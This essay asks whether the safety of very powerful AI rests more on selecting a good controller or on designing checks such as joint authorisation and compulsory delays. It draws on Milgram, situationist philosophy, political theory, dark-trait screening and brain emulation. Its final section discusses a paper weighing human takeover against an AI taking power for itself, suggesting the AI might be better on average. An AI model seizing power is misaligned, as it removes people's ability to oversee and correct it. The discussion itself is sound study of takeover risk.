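# Choosing a good person or designing a good situation: who should control powerful AI, and what the answer means for brain emulation

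## The experiments, the controller and the copied mind

The debate over who should control very powerful AI draws on an old question in psychology about how much conduct depends on the person and how much on the surroundings. In a simple case, one person will soon direct an AI system powerful enough to settle wars and elections, and a group of planners has limited time and money to make sure that this goes well. They could focus on choosing the person by interviewing and testing candidates, talking to people who had worked under them, and examining what each had done when cheating would have been easy. Or they could take whoever gets the post more or less as given and work on the surroundings, such as limits on what the AI may do, auditors who read its logs, and a second official who must consent to certain orders.

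Here, the controller is the person, group or emulated person who decides how to use a very powerful AI. Selection means seeking safety by choosing who becomes the controller. Situation design means seeking safety by arranging the controller's rules, oversight, incentives, information and the people around them. The two can be combined. Governments vet judges and also give litigants a right of appeal, and hardly anyone proposes dropping either practice. People disagree about which approach should get additional effort, and about how much protection a good controller offers once situation design has failed.

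Much of the case for situation design goes back to experiments in which ordinary people behaved far worse, or far better, than anyone who knew them would have guessed. Two of these experiments are especially well known.

### Milgram's obedience experiments

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. They included postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each was paid $4.50 for coming, which he could keep whatever happened afterwards. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant of 47 who posed as another volunteer but was Milgram's accomplice. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips read "Teacher", so the real volunteer always got that role.

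An experimenter in a grey technician's coat then strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The subject read out word pairs and had to give the learner a shock for every wrong answer, one step stronger each time. The panel in front of him had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and, for the last two switches, "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but the subject had felt a real 45-volt shock at the start. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded once more at 315 volts, and after that the subject heard nothing. Whenever a subject balked, the experimenter worked through four fixed replies, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the subject still refused after the fourth, the session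 ended.

Of the 40 men in Milgram's experiment, 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts, and the other 26, or 65 percent, went on to 450. Milgram had described the set-up beforehand to 14 Yale psychology students, whose predictions ranged from none to three people in a hundred reaching the end. Psychiatrists did no better when asked about a version in which the learner first demands his release at 150 volts. Milgram later recounted in *The Perils of Obedience* that they expected about one person in a thousand to give the strongest shock. In fact, 25 of 40 gave it.

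The obedient men were generally distressed. Many sweated, trembled and dug their nails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Some called the procedure senseless while carrying it out. Afterwards, the men rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14. Milgram thought they often acted against their values. If he was right, an examiner who had asked these men about their values the day before would have learned little about what they would do.

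Milgram then changed the set-up piece by piece. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes 18 variants, according to Scientific American. In an unpublished pilot the learner made no sound at all, and almost every subject went to 450 volts. With the learner in the same room, 40 percent did. Three other variants matter more for the problem of the controller:

- The experimenter gave his first instructions, left the room and continued by telephone. Only 9 of 40 subjects went to the end, and several gave weaker shocks than they had orders to give while assuring him that all was going to plan.
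- Two further "teachers", both accomplices, sat beside the subject and refused to go on partway through. Of 40 subjects, 4 went to the end.
- Two experimenters ran the session together, and at 150 volts one told the subject to stop while the other told him to continue. None of the 20 subjects went to the end, and nearly all of them stopped as soon as the two disagreed.

Milgram drew on similar volunteers throughout, so differences between them are a poor explanation for why almost everyone obeyed in some variants and no one did in others. A designer of institutions can build something like the last two variants by giving people colleagues who are free to refuse and by splitting authority between two people who may disagree.

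Milgram's results, though, apply most directly to the people an AI controller would need to rely on. His subjects were taking orders, while a controller would be giving them. The person in the laboratory most like a controller is the experimenter, whose character and conduct Milgram did not study. The results are weaker evidence about the controller, but they do give a reason to doubt that decent people stay decent in unfamiliar surroundings.

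### Darley and Batson's hurried students

The second study was modeled on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite (a temple official) walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) wanted to know what separates people who stop from those who walk on. They gave 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary questionnaires that measured whether they treated religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, or as a search for meaning. Forty-seven returned for a second session, and the analysis covers 40 of them.

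In that session each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable or on the jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent the student to the building next door to record it. Each student was randomly assigned to hear from the assistant that he was late and should hurry, that the people there were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, every student walked through an alley and passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

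Sixty-three percent of the students with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with 45 percent of those in a moderate hurry and 10 percent of those who believed they were late. A few students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. None of the measures of religiosity predicted who would help.

Of the students who had the parable in mind, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of the others, a difference Darley and Batson report as not statistically significant. With 40 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size, so it is weak evidence that the topic of the talk made no difference. Hurry correlated with the amount of help at −0.42. Squaring that gives about 18 percent of the variation, so most of the difference between students is unexplained. The questionnaires measured styles of religion, and nobody had tested the students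 for kindness.

Darley and Batson also found that personality was related to how students helped. Among the 16 who helped, those who scored high on religion as a search tended to offer tentative help and to listen when the man said he was all right. The more doctrinally orthodox were more likely to persist with a plan of their own, such as taking him for coffee. Darley and Batson's explanation was that people decide in an instant whether to stop, and the situation largely governs that decision, but they decide more slowly how to help, which leaves room for character. A controller would make many decisions of the slower kind, which is a problem for anyone who uses this study to argue that character hardly matters for such a post.

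### What situationists conclude

Situationism is the view that differences in people's situations explain more of the differences in their conduct than stable character traits do. The philosopher John Doris used it to criticise Aristotelian theories of ethics, in which a virtuous person acts well even under heavy pressure. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) makes three claims. The first is that differences between situations account for more of the variation in behaviour across a population than differences between people do, so the safest prediction about any individual is that he will do roughly what most others would do in his place. The second is that the evidence gives little reason to believe people have what Doris calls robust traits, meaning traits that hold up when the situation pushes against them. The third is that good and bad dispositions coexist in the same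 person, so someone who is honest in one setting may well be dishonest in another.

His opening example involves an even more minor circumstance than a hurried walk. Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones and had a stranger drop a folder of papers in front of each caller who came out. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who found none.

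Doris accepts that someone may act the same way year after year in situations that closely resemble each other, and he calls the dispositions behind such habits local traits. A candidate's record might therefore be an excellent guide to how she will run another company or ministry, but it is a much poorer guide to how she would act in a post unlike any that anyone has held, such as sole direction of a very powerful AI.

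Psychologists and philosophers dispute how well the classic experiments stand up and how much follows from them. One reply, which Doris considers, is that virtue lies in seeing a situation rightly, and that pressure can change how a good person acts without changing what they see. He answers that nobody would want to be remembered for admirable perceptions and average behaviour. The reply is even less useful to the planners, because they need to know what the controller will do.

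### Why copy a mind

So far the controller has been a living person and the AI a separate thing. Some people concerned with AI safety have proposed merging the two. They start from a problem with designed AI, which engineers build and train rather than copy from a particular brain. Such a system needs goals, but nobody knows how to write down what humans value in a form that a machine could safely follow to the letter. People cannot list everything they care about, and a machine that pursues an incomplete list may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. Copying a whole person seems to avoid this problem, because the person's values are copied with the rest of the mind and nobody has to spell them out.

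A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. This is the property that matters for safety, because a controller will face decisions that no record of the original person covers.

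Supporters usually claim that an emulation could be trusted as far as a human, not that it would be perfectly safe. They think this is further than one can trust a designed AI whose motives may be unlike anything in human experience. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, has remarked that people in the field widely preferred that high-fidelity uploads, another name for emulations, arrive before AI. Zanichelli and colleagues list the hope of easier alignment among the motives for pursuing brain emulation, along with basic science and medicine. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, distinguishes two proposed uses. Emulations might themselves be the first very powerful AI, or they might serve as "a way to scale trusted human cognition during a critical period", for example by supervising other systems.

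The word "trusted" raises the planners' problem again. Somebody must choose whom to copy, and the copy will have that person's vanity and temper as well as the good qualities that led to the choice. It will also wake up in circumstances that no human has lived in. Trust between people developed among beings with bodies, colleagues, laws to answer to and fairly little power. If situationists are right, part of what looks like a trustworthy character comes from those surroundings, which a brain scan does not capture. On the other hand, whoever runs the computer can control an emulation's surroundings far more closely than anyone can control a living person's, and can stop and restart the emulation at will.

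### How far brain emulation has come

No human emulation exists, nor does a faithful emulation of any smaller animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that in 2025 complete wiring diagrams existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, with the larval zebrafish's close to complete. The largest human reconstruction covered about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that in June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton added a single map of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 160,000 neurons. No complete mouse map exists yet.

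In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems went further, announcing that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, though The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company had not released the part that links the two. Lifelike movement is also weak evidence that an emulation is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) wired a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result was highly realistic fly walking, even though the combination is biologically meaningless. After a wave of online videos supposedly showing fly brains playing computer games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating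 a human brain is probably a few decades away.

Most existing brain models hold the connections between neurons fixed, so they cannot learn or form new memories. To run as a person does for more than a few minutes, an emulation would need the rules by which a brain rewires itself over hours and days, and these depend on poorly understood molecular machinery. The sceptical memo compares getting these rules slightly wrong to taking a drug for years. The copy would be recognisably the same person, but with altered learning, emotional control and personality, so planners who had picked the original for her steadiness could not assume that the copy had kept it.

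## The case for designing the situation

If conduct depends on circumstances as much as situationists believe, the practical advice is to work on the circumstances. Gilbert Harman, a Princeton philosopher who began making this argument in 1999, gave the most sweeping version of this advice. He wrote in 2000 that "it is better to abandon all thought and talk of character and virtue" (quoted in Zeller, 2007, *Virtue, Virtue Skepticism, and the Milgram Studies*). He thought that explaining people's actions by their character had disastrous effects on how people understand each other, which social programmes they support and how they see international affairs.

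Harman's later wording is milder and more useful to the planners. *Skepticism about Character Traits* (Harman 2009) recommends "less emphasis on moral education and on building character" and more effort to arrange institutions that keep people out of situations in which they will act badly. His main example is the killing in the former Yugoslavia, which many people attribute to old ethnic hatreds. Harman prefers the political theorist Russell Hardin's explanation. Where resources are scarce, a successful coalition benefits its members at everyone else's expense, and ethnicity is a convenient way to tell members from outsiders. The threat of one such coalition leads other groups to form their own, and if enough is at stake the struggle turns violent. People who understand how the struggle arose may find ways to end it, whereas blaming hatred may lead them to conclude that they can do nothing.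 Harman also complains that voters discuss candidates' alleged character instead of policies.

Doris applies the same thinking to private life. In his example, a married man has had a long flirtation with a colleague, who invites him to dinner while his wife is out of town. If he trusts his character, he will go, reasoning that he is a decent person and a little wine does no harm. Doris advises him to decline, because he can be sure that he values fidelity and still doubt that he will act on it "once the candles are lit and the wine begins to flow".

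Doris's advice depends on timing. The man can refuse fairly easily over the telephone, in what Doris calls a "cool" context, but much less easily at the table. For the controller of a powerful AI, the cool context is the period before she takes the post. At that point she gives up little by agreeing to a fixed term or a second signature, and she may even want these limits. Once she has the AI and a crisis to deal with, she will see them as obstacles.

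A candidate's own assurances are a poor guide to how she would behave. In a survey Doris recounts, Milgram asked people how strong a shock they themselves would give. The average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody named more than 300. The actual subjects in a standard version of the experiment went to 360 volts on average. A candidate who promises never to abuse her position may be as sincere and as mistaken as the people in that survey. Doris admits that his remedy has limits, because dangerous situations are often hard to recognise from inside, and people who have read about Milgram may still not notice when a meeting they are in resembles his experiment. This is a good reason for arrangements that operate whether or not the controller notices any danger.

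D'Cruz (2015), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Moral Consequence of Consistency*, objects that Doris's advice amounts to hedging, which is incompatible with trust. In his example, Seth promises Ingrid to leave the last macaroons for her dinner guests, but she buys ice cream on the way home in case he eats them, so she evidently does not trust him. D'Cruz speculates that people who thought this way about everyone might become less trustworthy themselves. That would be a serious loss between friends, but it matters less in a public office, where requiring a second signature from every holder does not imply distrust of the current one.

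### Designing for bad rulers

The argument for institutions that can survive a poor ruler is more than two thousand years older than Milgram's laboratory. Han Fei, a Chinese political thinker of the third century BCE, adopted the earlier thinker Shen Dao's view that rulers govern through the power of their position, not through personal worth. *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* describes chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi* as a defence and improvement of Shen's ideas. One objection was that a throne is as useful to a tyrant as to a sage. Han Fei replied that great sages and great tyrants each appear about once in a thousand generations, and that almost all other rulers are mediocre but can keep order if the laws are clear. He compared a state that neglects its laws and waits for a sage to a starving man who waits a hundred days for fine grain and meat.

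Han Fei was writing about hereditary monarchs, whom nobody selects, and his laws were mainly a way for the ruler to control ministers and subjects. He accepted the great harm an occasional tyrant would do because he expected a thousand generations of order for each one of disorder. That tradeoff is reasonable only if bad reigns end, and a malicious controller could use an AI to stay in power indefinitely. Han Fei's argument therefore applies much better to mediocre controllers than to malicious ones.

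Later European and American writers were more concerned with restraining the rulers themselves. Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), reports a maxim of political writers that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who cares only for his private interest. The constitution should therefore make it in his interest to serve the public. Otherwise, these writers held, people's only protection is their rulers' good will, which is no security at all.

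Hume thought the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave was true in politics but false in fact. He found this strange, and explained it by how people behave in groups. Concern for reputation restrains individuals, but a party member can count on his own side's approval as long as he serves its interests. A board of the controller's allies might therefore restrain her less than her own conscience would. Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim directly from Hume, and it became part of the American argument about checks on government.

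James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, that if angels governed, nobody would need to control the government. Because humans govern, he wrote, the government must be able to control the population and must also be made to control itself. Madison regarded elections as the main safeguard but wanted further precautions in case they failed. His plan gave each branch of government the means to resist the others and tied officials' ambitions to the powers of their offices. An ambitious senator then has a selfish reason to oppose a president who takes over the Senate's work. The plan requires little public spirit, but it does require several officials with enough power to resist one another.

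In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the question "who should rule?" had misled political thinkers since Plato. Nearly everyone answers that the best or wisest should, but that answer doesn't help when such people are hard to find. Popper proposed asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and that it was sensible to prepare for the worst while trying to get the best. He most valued arrangements that let people remove a government without bloodshed. He also thought personnel mattered, and compared institutions to fortresses, which need a good garrison as well as a good design.

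### What the conclusion needs

None of these older writers relied on experiments, which suggests that the case for situation design does not stand or fall with situationism. People who want institutions to restrain the controller may hold any of three beliefs, and they often run them together:

- Nobody has a stable good character.
- Some people have one, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance.
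- Some people have one and examiners can usually identify them, but one mistake would do too much damage for safety to rest on the examiners' judgement.

The claim that nobody has a stable good character is the hardest to defend, and even Harman doesn't make it. He writes that social psychology does not demonstrate that there are no character traits, but only undermines people's confidence that such traits obviously exist. Doris considers the reply that virtue is real but extremely rare, in which case Milgram's results are roughly what one should expect. He answers that if virtue is so rare, virtue ethics is much less attractive, since its supporters usually say that a good upbringing can produce virtue.

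The rarer good character is, the more accurate a test for it has to be before the planners can rely on a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in fifty has the character the post demands, and that a test passes all such candidates but also wrongly passes one in ten of the others. Out of fifty candidates, the test will pass the one suitable person and about five unsuitable ones.

Doris mentions Eduard Wirths, a physician who secretly treated Jewish patients after it became illegal and later became a war criminal at Auschwitz. An examiner who searched his past for signs of courage and decency would have found them. His case shows that a person can act well at real risk and later act terribly in another post, though a single case cannot show how often good records mislead.

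Experiments give some reason to doubt that examiners can recognise good character, but most of this evidence is less direct than it looks. The psychiatrists who misjudged Milgram's subjects used a description to predict how a group would behave, and Darley and Batson's questionnaires did not test kindness. Neither study seriously tried to identify in advance which individuals would behave well, so how well a test designed for that purpose would work remains unknown from these results.

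Someone who dismissed every situationist experiment could still accept the argument from the size of the possible damage. D'Cruz observes that people hedge more as the stakes rise, other things being equal, and few stakes are higher than control of a very powerful AI. If planners choose well 19 times out of 20, and institutions stop nine out of ten bad controllers from doing serious harm, the risk of a disaster falls from one in 20 to one in 200. This assumes that the worst controllers are no better than the others at getting around the checks, which is doubtful.

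The same arithmetic also supports careful selection. If better vetting reduced bad choices from one in 20 to one in 40, it would halve the remaining risk, with or without the institutions. High stakes therefore justify adding checks to a careful choice of person. Harman's stronger advice, to move effort away from character, is justified only if more effort on character would achieve little. That depends on how well anyone can build or identify good character, and the situationist evidence matters most for this question.

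### From the laboratory to the controller's office

The experiments also give some guidance on which checks to build. The following table pairs features that changed how people behaved in the laboratory with arrangements for the controller of a powerful AI. The pairings are inferences, since nobody has tried these arrangements on a person in that role. Most of the arrangements would work through the people around the controller, whose position is more like that of Milgram's subjects than the controller's is.

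| What changed conduct | Arrangement it suggests | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who refused to continue | Protected dissent: secure jobs and legal protection for staff who refuse or report an order | Milgram's accomplices risked nothing, while a real official may lose a career |
| Two authorities who disagreed | Joint authorisation: major orders need the consent of two people whom different bodies appoint | The two experimenters had equal standing, which a deputy who owes her job to the controller does not |
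| A victim in the same room | Outside audit of the AI's effects, with hearings for the people it has harmed | A report or hearing is far less vivid than a person in pain nearby |
| Hurry | A compulsory delay before irreversible acts | Some emergencies are real, and a controller may invent others |
| Small steps towards severe harm | A fixed term, and limits that the planners write down beforehand | A controller may extend the term or revise the limits by small steps too |

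Gradual escalation matters here because a controller is likely to acquire dangerous powers one extension at a time. Zeller discusses an explanation of Milgram's results by the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett. Each shock was only slightly stronger than the last, so a subject who wanted to stop had to explain why this one was wrong when the previous one had been acceptable. If a limit was written down beforehand, an official can justify stopping by saying that the next step crosses it. A fixed term also helps, because a successor has not approved the earlier steps and can object to the whole course without having to excuse her own part in it. Zeller points out that subjects could have given the increasing severity itself as their reason, and that some did stop partway. Small steps evidently make stopping harder but not impossible.

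Ross and Nisbett also guessed that virtually nobody would have gone to 450 volts if subjects could have ended the session at once by pressing a button, instead of having to outlast the experimenter's four replies. This suggests letting any one of several named officials halt an AI operation in a single step, and making those who want to continue argue for restarting it. But the button's effect is only a conjecture, and an official who can stop everything can also obstruct a good decision.

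Zeller argues that the obedient subjects carried on partly because they were reliable, cooperative and inclined to trust people in authority. These traits are useful in ordinary life, and employers look for them. If she is right, a careful recruiter might fill the controller's office with the people who find it hardest to refuse. Legal protection for dissent may do little for staff who would never think of using it. It would probably be better to make objecting part of some employees' jobs, so that conscientious people object because they have agreed to do so.

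A compulsory delay is one of the few arrangements that would affect the controller directly. Its value depends on what happens while she waits. Doris suggests that some of Darley and Batson's hurried students failed to help because haste kept them from noticing that the man needed help. If so, someone with no stake in the decision should tell the controller during the delay who is likely to suffer from it. Otherwise she may spend the extra days on other business and then sign the same order.

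Designers cannot remove every bad influence on the people controlling an AI, because some are so minor that nobody would think to regulate them. D'Cruz lists a 1975 study by Mathews and Canon in which people were five times less likely to help an injured man when a loud lawn mower was running nearby. Because such influences are hard to foresee, general safeguards, such as a second opinion from someone in another building, look more promising than attempts to create a perfect working environment.

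Situation design is also compatible with holding the controller personally responsible. In *No Character or Personality* (2003), Harman rejects the idea that giving up virtue ethics means giving up free will and moral responsibility. The controller's incentives can therefore include penalties for abuse, provided that someone remains able to impose them.

The people around the controller matter as well. D'Cruz describes the philosopher Maria Merritt's proposal that people behave consistently well only with continuing support from the relationships and expectations around them. On her view, a controller who was honest as a judge or a company director was honest partly because her colleagues expected it. A post that removes her from all such people, or surrounds her with people who depend on her favour, would take away part of what made her a good candidate. The terms of the post could require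 her to keep working with people who knew her before, whom she cannot dismiss and who do not benefit from her success.

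## The case for choosing the person

A second signature protects nobody if the second official signs whatever reaches her desk. People carry out every check on power, so planners who focus on the checks still have to choose those people. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE and by tradition Han Fei's teacher, went further. "There is only governance by men, not governance by law," he wrote, in the translation quoted in *The Chinese Philosopher All Libertarians Should Know*. His example was the legendary archer Yi, whose methods survived him but did not produce another Yi in every generation. Laws also need people to apply them, and they do not cover every case. Xunzi thought a good ruler could manage with sketchy laws, while a bad one would misapply even complete laws and not know what to do when circumstances changed. That last point matters most for the controller of a powerful AI,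 because she will face many decisions that nobody foresaw when drafting the limits on her power.

Xunzi also saw value in institutions. De Bary, in *The "Constitutional Tradition" in China*, notes that he placed great weight on rites, the customary rules of family and public life, as a way of cultivating people's feelings. His policies largely matched those of the earlier Confucian Mencius, who held that neither virtue nor laws are enough on their own. *On the View that People and Not Institutions Bear Primary Credit* (Tiwald, 2019) distinguishes several claims made by Confucians of this kind, including that once rules are good enough to be workable, improving them further is unlikely to achieve much by itself. Someone who believes this can keep a safeguard such as the second signature and still put further effort into choosing the right person. The argument is stronger for an established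 government than for control of a powerful AI, because nobody has yet shown that any set of rules for whoever controls one is workable.

Huang Zongxi, writing in the seventeenth century after the fall of the Ming dynasty, reversed Xunzi's sentence: "Only if there is governance by law can there be governance by men." He complained that dynasties had written laws to protect their own hold on the empire, and that these laws restricted able officials. He thought good laws would let able people do their work while limiting the damage bad ones could do. But he did not think law was enough by itself, and Tiwald finds his view of institutional reform more mixed than scholars usually assume.

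Madison also put the choice of person first in *Federalist* No. 57, published later in the same month as No. 51. He wrote that a constitution should obtain rulers with the "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue, the common good", and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. He was defending the planned House of Representatives, where elections would serve both purposes. Voters would choose people they respected, who would need to win re-election two years later to keep their seats. A controller who never stands for re-election would not have this reason to stay virtuous.

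President Donald Trump gave the plainest recent statement of the selection view on 14 September 2026, as leaders of AI companies were calling for more oversight. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Taken alone, this goes further than Xunzi or Madison, since it leaves no role for other precautions. But according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, Trump also said that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies. Together, the remarks suggest that he thinks existing law is sufficient and that what matters is who applies it.

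### If good character is rare

Some of Milgram's subjects refused to finish, and a few of Darley and Batson's most hurried students stopped to help. Several philosophers have defended a reply that Doris considered, that virtue is difficult and most people never achieve it. Micah Lott, in *Situationism, Skill, and the Rarity of Virtue* (2014), compares virtue with skill. Very few of the many people who learn the violin could play a concerto, but that doesn't mean nobody can.

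We cannot tell from the experiments whether virtue is rare or absent. The people who refused to continue in Milgram's experiment are poor examples of virtue, since even the first to stop had already given 20 shocks. But if one person in fifty had the character to refuse much earlier, there would still be about a 45 percent chance that a random group of 40 included no such person.

Other philosophers argue that the experiments measured the wrong thing. Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), objects that situationists treat a trait as an isolated tendency to act in one way, such as stopping to help. In the older tradition, virtue includes judgement about competing claims. A hurried student who walked past the man in the doorway had agreed to help an experimenter who was waiting for him, so he may have weighed two obligations badly rather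 than been indifferent. Gopal Sreenivasan's *Errors about Errors* (2002) makes a related point about studies of honesty in schoolchildren. A child who lies to keep a classmate out of trouble may see this as loyalty, so counting it as dishonesty could make her look less consistent than she is.

These replies defend the idea of virtue but make the planners' task harder. If virtue is rare, they cannot fill the post by seniority, inheritance or lottery and expect a good result. They have to find the exception, and when only one candidate in fifty is suitable, as in the earlier example, even a fairly accurate test passes mostly the wrong people. A second test with the same error rate would cut the number of unsuitable people who pass from about five per round of fifty candidates to about one every two rounds. But this assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, and a candidate charming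 enough to mislead one panel will probably mislead the next.

If virtue depends on judgement, the planners cannot measure it by counting good deeds, because someone who had merely avoided trouble might have the same record as someone who had thought carefully about what was right. The planners would have to learn why a candidate acted as she did, which takes longer and relies more on her own account.

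### If most character is mixed

Christian Miller, in *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014), agrees that most people lack the virtues but denies that they lack stable traits. He thinks most people have mixed traits, which are lasting sets of beliefs and desires that lead to good conduct in some circumstances and bad conduct in others. For example, a woman's disposition to help may combine real concern for others with a strong fear of embarrassment. She helps a stranger pick up his dropped papers when nobody else is there, but stays in her seat when everyone around her ignores a cry from the next room. Someone who knew about her fear could have predicted both, even though she would seem inconsistent to someone who only counted her helpful acts.

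Miller treats cheating in a similar way. Many people cheat when they expect to get away with it, but they cheat less than they could because they also want to keep thinking of themselves as honest. Neither "honest" nor "dishonest" describes such a person well, although her motives may stay the same for years.

On this view, selection is useful even though no candidate is virtuous, because the planners can match the arrangements to the person. To do so, they should ask what each candidate wants and fears, and which circumstances bring out each motive. For instance, a candidate who is generous but hates confrontation would need deputies whose job is to bring her bad news.

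Miller still concedes a great deal to situationists. Mixed traits, like Doris's local traits, make a good record a poor guide to how a candidate will behave in an unfamiliar post, because the post may bring out a motive that nothing in the candidate's earlier life tested. Personality psychologists measure how large these differences between people are and how well they carry over from one setting to another.

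### Screening out the worst

Planners who cannot find an exceptionally good person can at least try to avoid an exceptionally bad one. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that a few people with extreme personalities could do lasting damage if they gained control of advanced technology. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

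- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt
- sadism: pleasure in other people's suffering

These traits tend to occur together, and mild forms are common. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people who have at least some of them to a highly elevated degree.

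Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They acknowledge that people may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that ideologies plausibly mattered more than leaders' personalities. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. This suggests that the person mattered, though the Soviet Union had also changed greatly between 1935 and 1985.

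Estimates of how common such people are depend heavily on the definition. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults and put the prevalence of psychopathy at about 4.5 percent overall and 12.9 percent among managers, executives and certain other professional groups. Studies that used a standard clinical checklist, which gives more weight to criminal behaviour, found a prevalence of only 1.2 percent in the general population. In a survey of 43,093 US adults, Trull and colleagues (2010) found that 6.2 percent met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder if at least one symptom had to cause problems in the person's life. The figure fell to about 1 percent if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to cause problems. Both definitions exclude the kind of person the planners should worry about, someone whose narcissism has only helped her career.

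The people who reach the final shortlist may be worse than average. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a short questionnaire on dark traits in general. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. Students are an odd comparison group for politicians, and both groups rated themselves. Still, Althaus and Baumann give a plausible reason to expect such a difference. People with these traits often crave power, and in a violent struggle for it, anyone unwilling to betray others is at a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann add that choosing leaders by lot or by inheritance might be safer than a competition that favours the ruthless.

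Most existing tests are questionnaires or interviews, which a clever candidate can easily manipulate. Althaus and Baumann want measures that are hard to fake. They suggest asking former colleagues and other associates about candidates and investigating candidates' pasts, much as governments do before granting a top-secret clearance. They also consider tests whose purpose is hidden from the candidate, but conclude from a brief look at the literature that the few existing ones have low validity. Brain imaging might one day reveal that someone enjoys watching others suffer. But researchers would have to develop such a method partly by studying people with a diagnosis, and the most dangerous people rarely get one because they control their impulses and stay out of trouble.

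They acknowledge other weaknesses. A government could use the tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths, and any imperfect test will fail some harmless people and pass some dangerous ones. Experienced judges of character have also made terrible mistakes. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements, and Chamberlain trusted Hitler far too long.

Screening out dangerous candidates nevertheless has an advantage over searching for a saint. Suppose that 45 candidates in 1,000 are dangerous, and that a test detects 90 percent of them and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the others. Four or five dangerous candidates will pass, along with about 860 harmless ones. If the planners then choose at random among those who passed, the chance of a dangerous controller falls from 4.5 percent to about 0.5 percent. A test of roughly this accuracy was nearly useless for finding one good person in fifty,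 but it works here because most candidates are acceptable and the planners need only one, so wrongful rejections matter little.

Screening helps much less if dangerous people are both more likely to apply and better at hiding. If 130 of 1,000 applicants are dangerous and the test catches only a third of them, the risk of choosing a dangerous person falls from 13 percent to about 10. Screening therefore works far better if the examiners can use evidence that candidates do not control, such as accounts from people who once worked under them.

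Even perfect screening would leave the planners with an ordinary person, and ordinary people gave the shocks in Milgram's laboratory. Althaus and Baumann accept that situations strongly affect behaviour and that power tends to corrupt. They also consider the separation of powers a promising way to keep malevolent people out. The two approaches complement each other, because screening targets the tyrants whom Han Fei's laws could not restrain but does little about the mediocre rulers for whom he wrote them.

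Althaus and Baumann would apply the same screening to anyone whose brain is copied, especially the first few people, because early emulations might greatly influence what follows. They caution that competition among emulations could lead to malevolent ones later, even if none of the first were malevolent.

### Who would seize control

A person might also take control of a powerful AI without anyone's consent. Davidson (2025) asks in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* whether that would be worse than an AI taking power for itself. He starts with the average case, in which he thinks the AI would be better. Evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness, while developers can train an AI to be kind and monitor it much more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

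Averages are the wrong comparison, however, because most people would never try to take over the world. Davidson argues that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that someone who seized power for himself and a small group would probably be self-obsessed and high in dark traits. Such a person might also be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson considers less likely in an AI.

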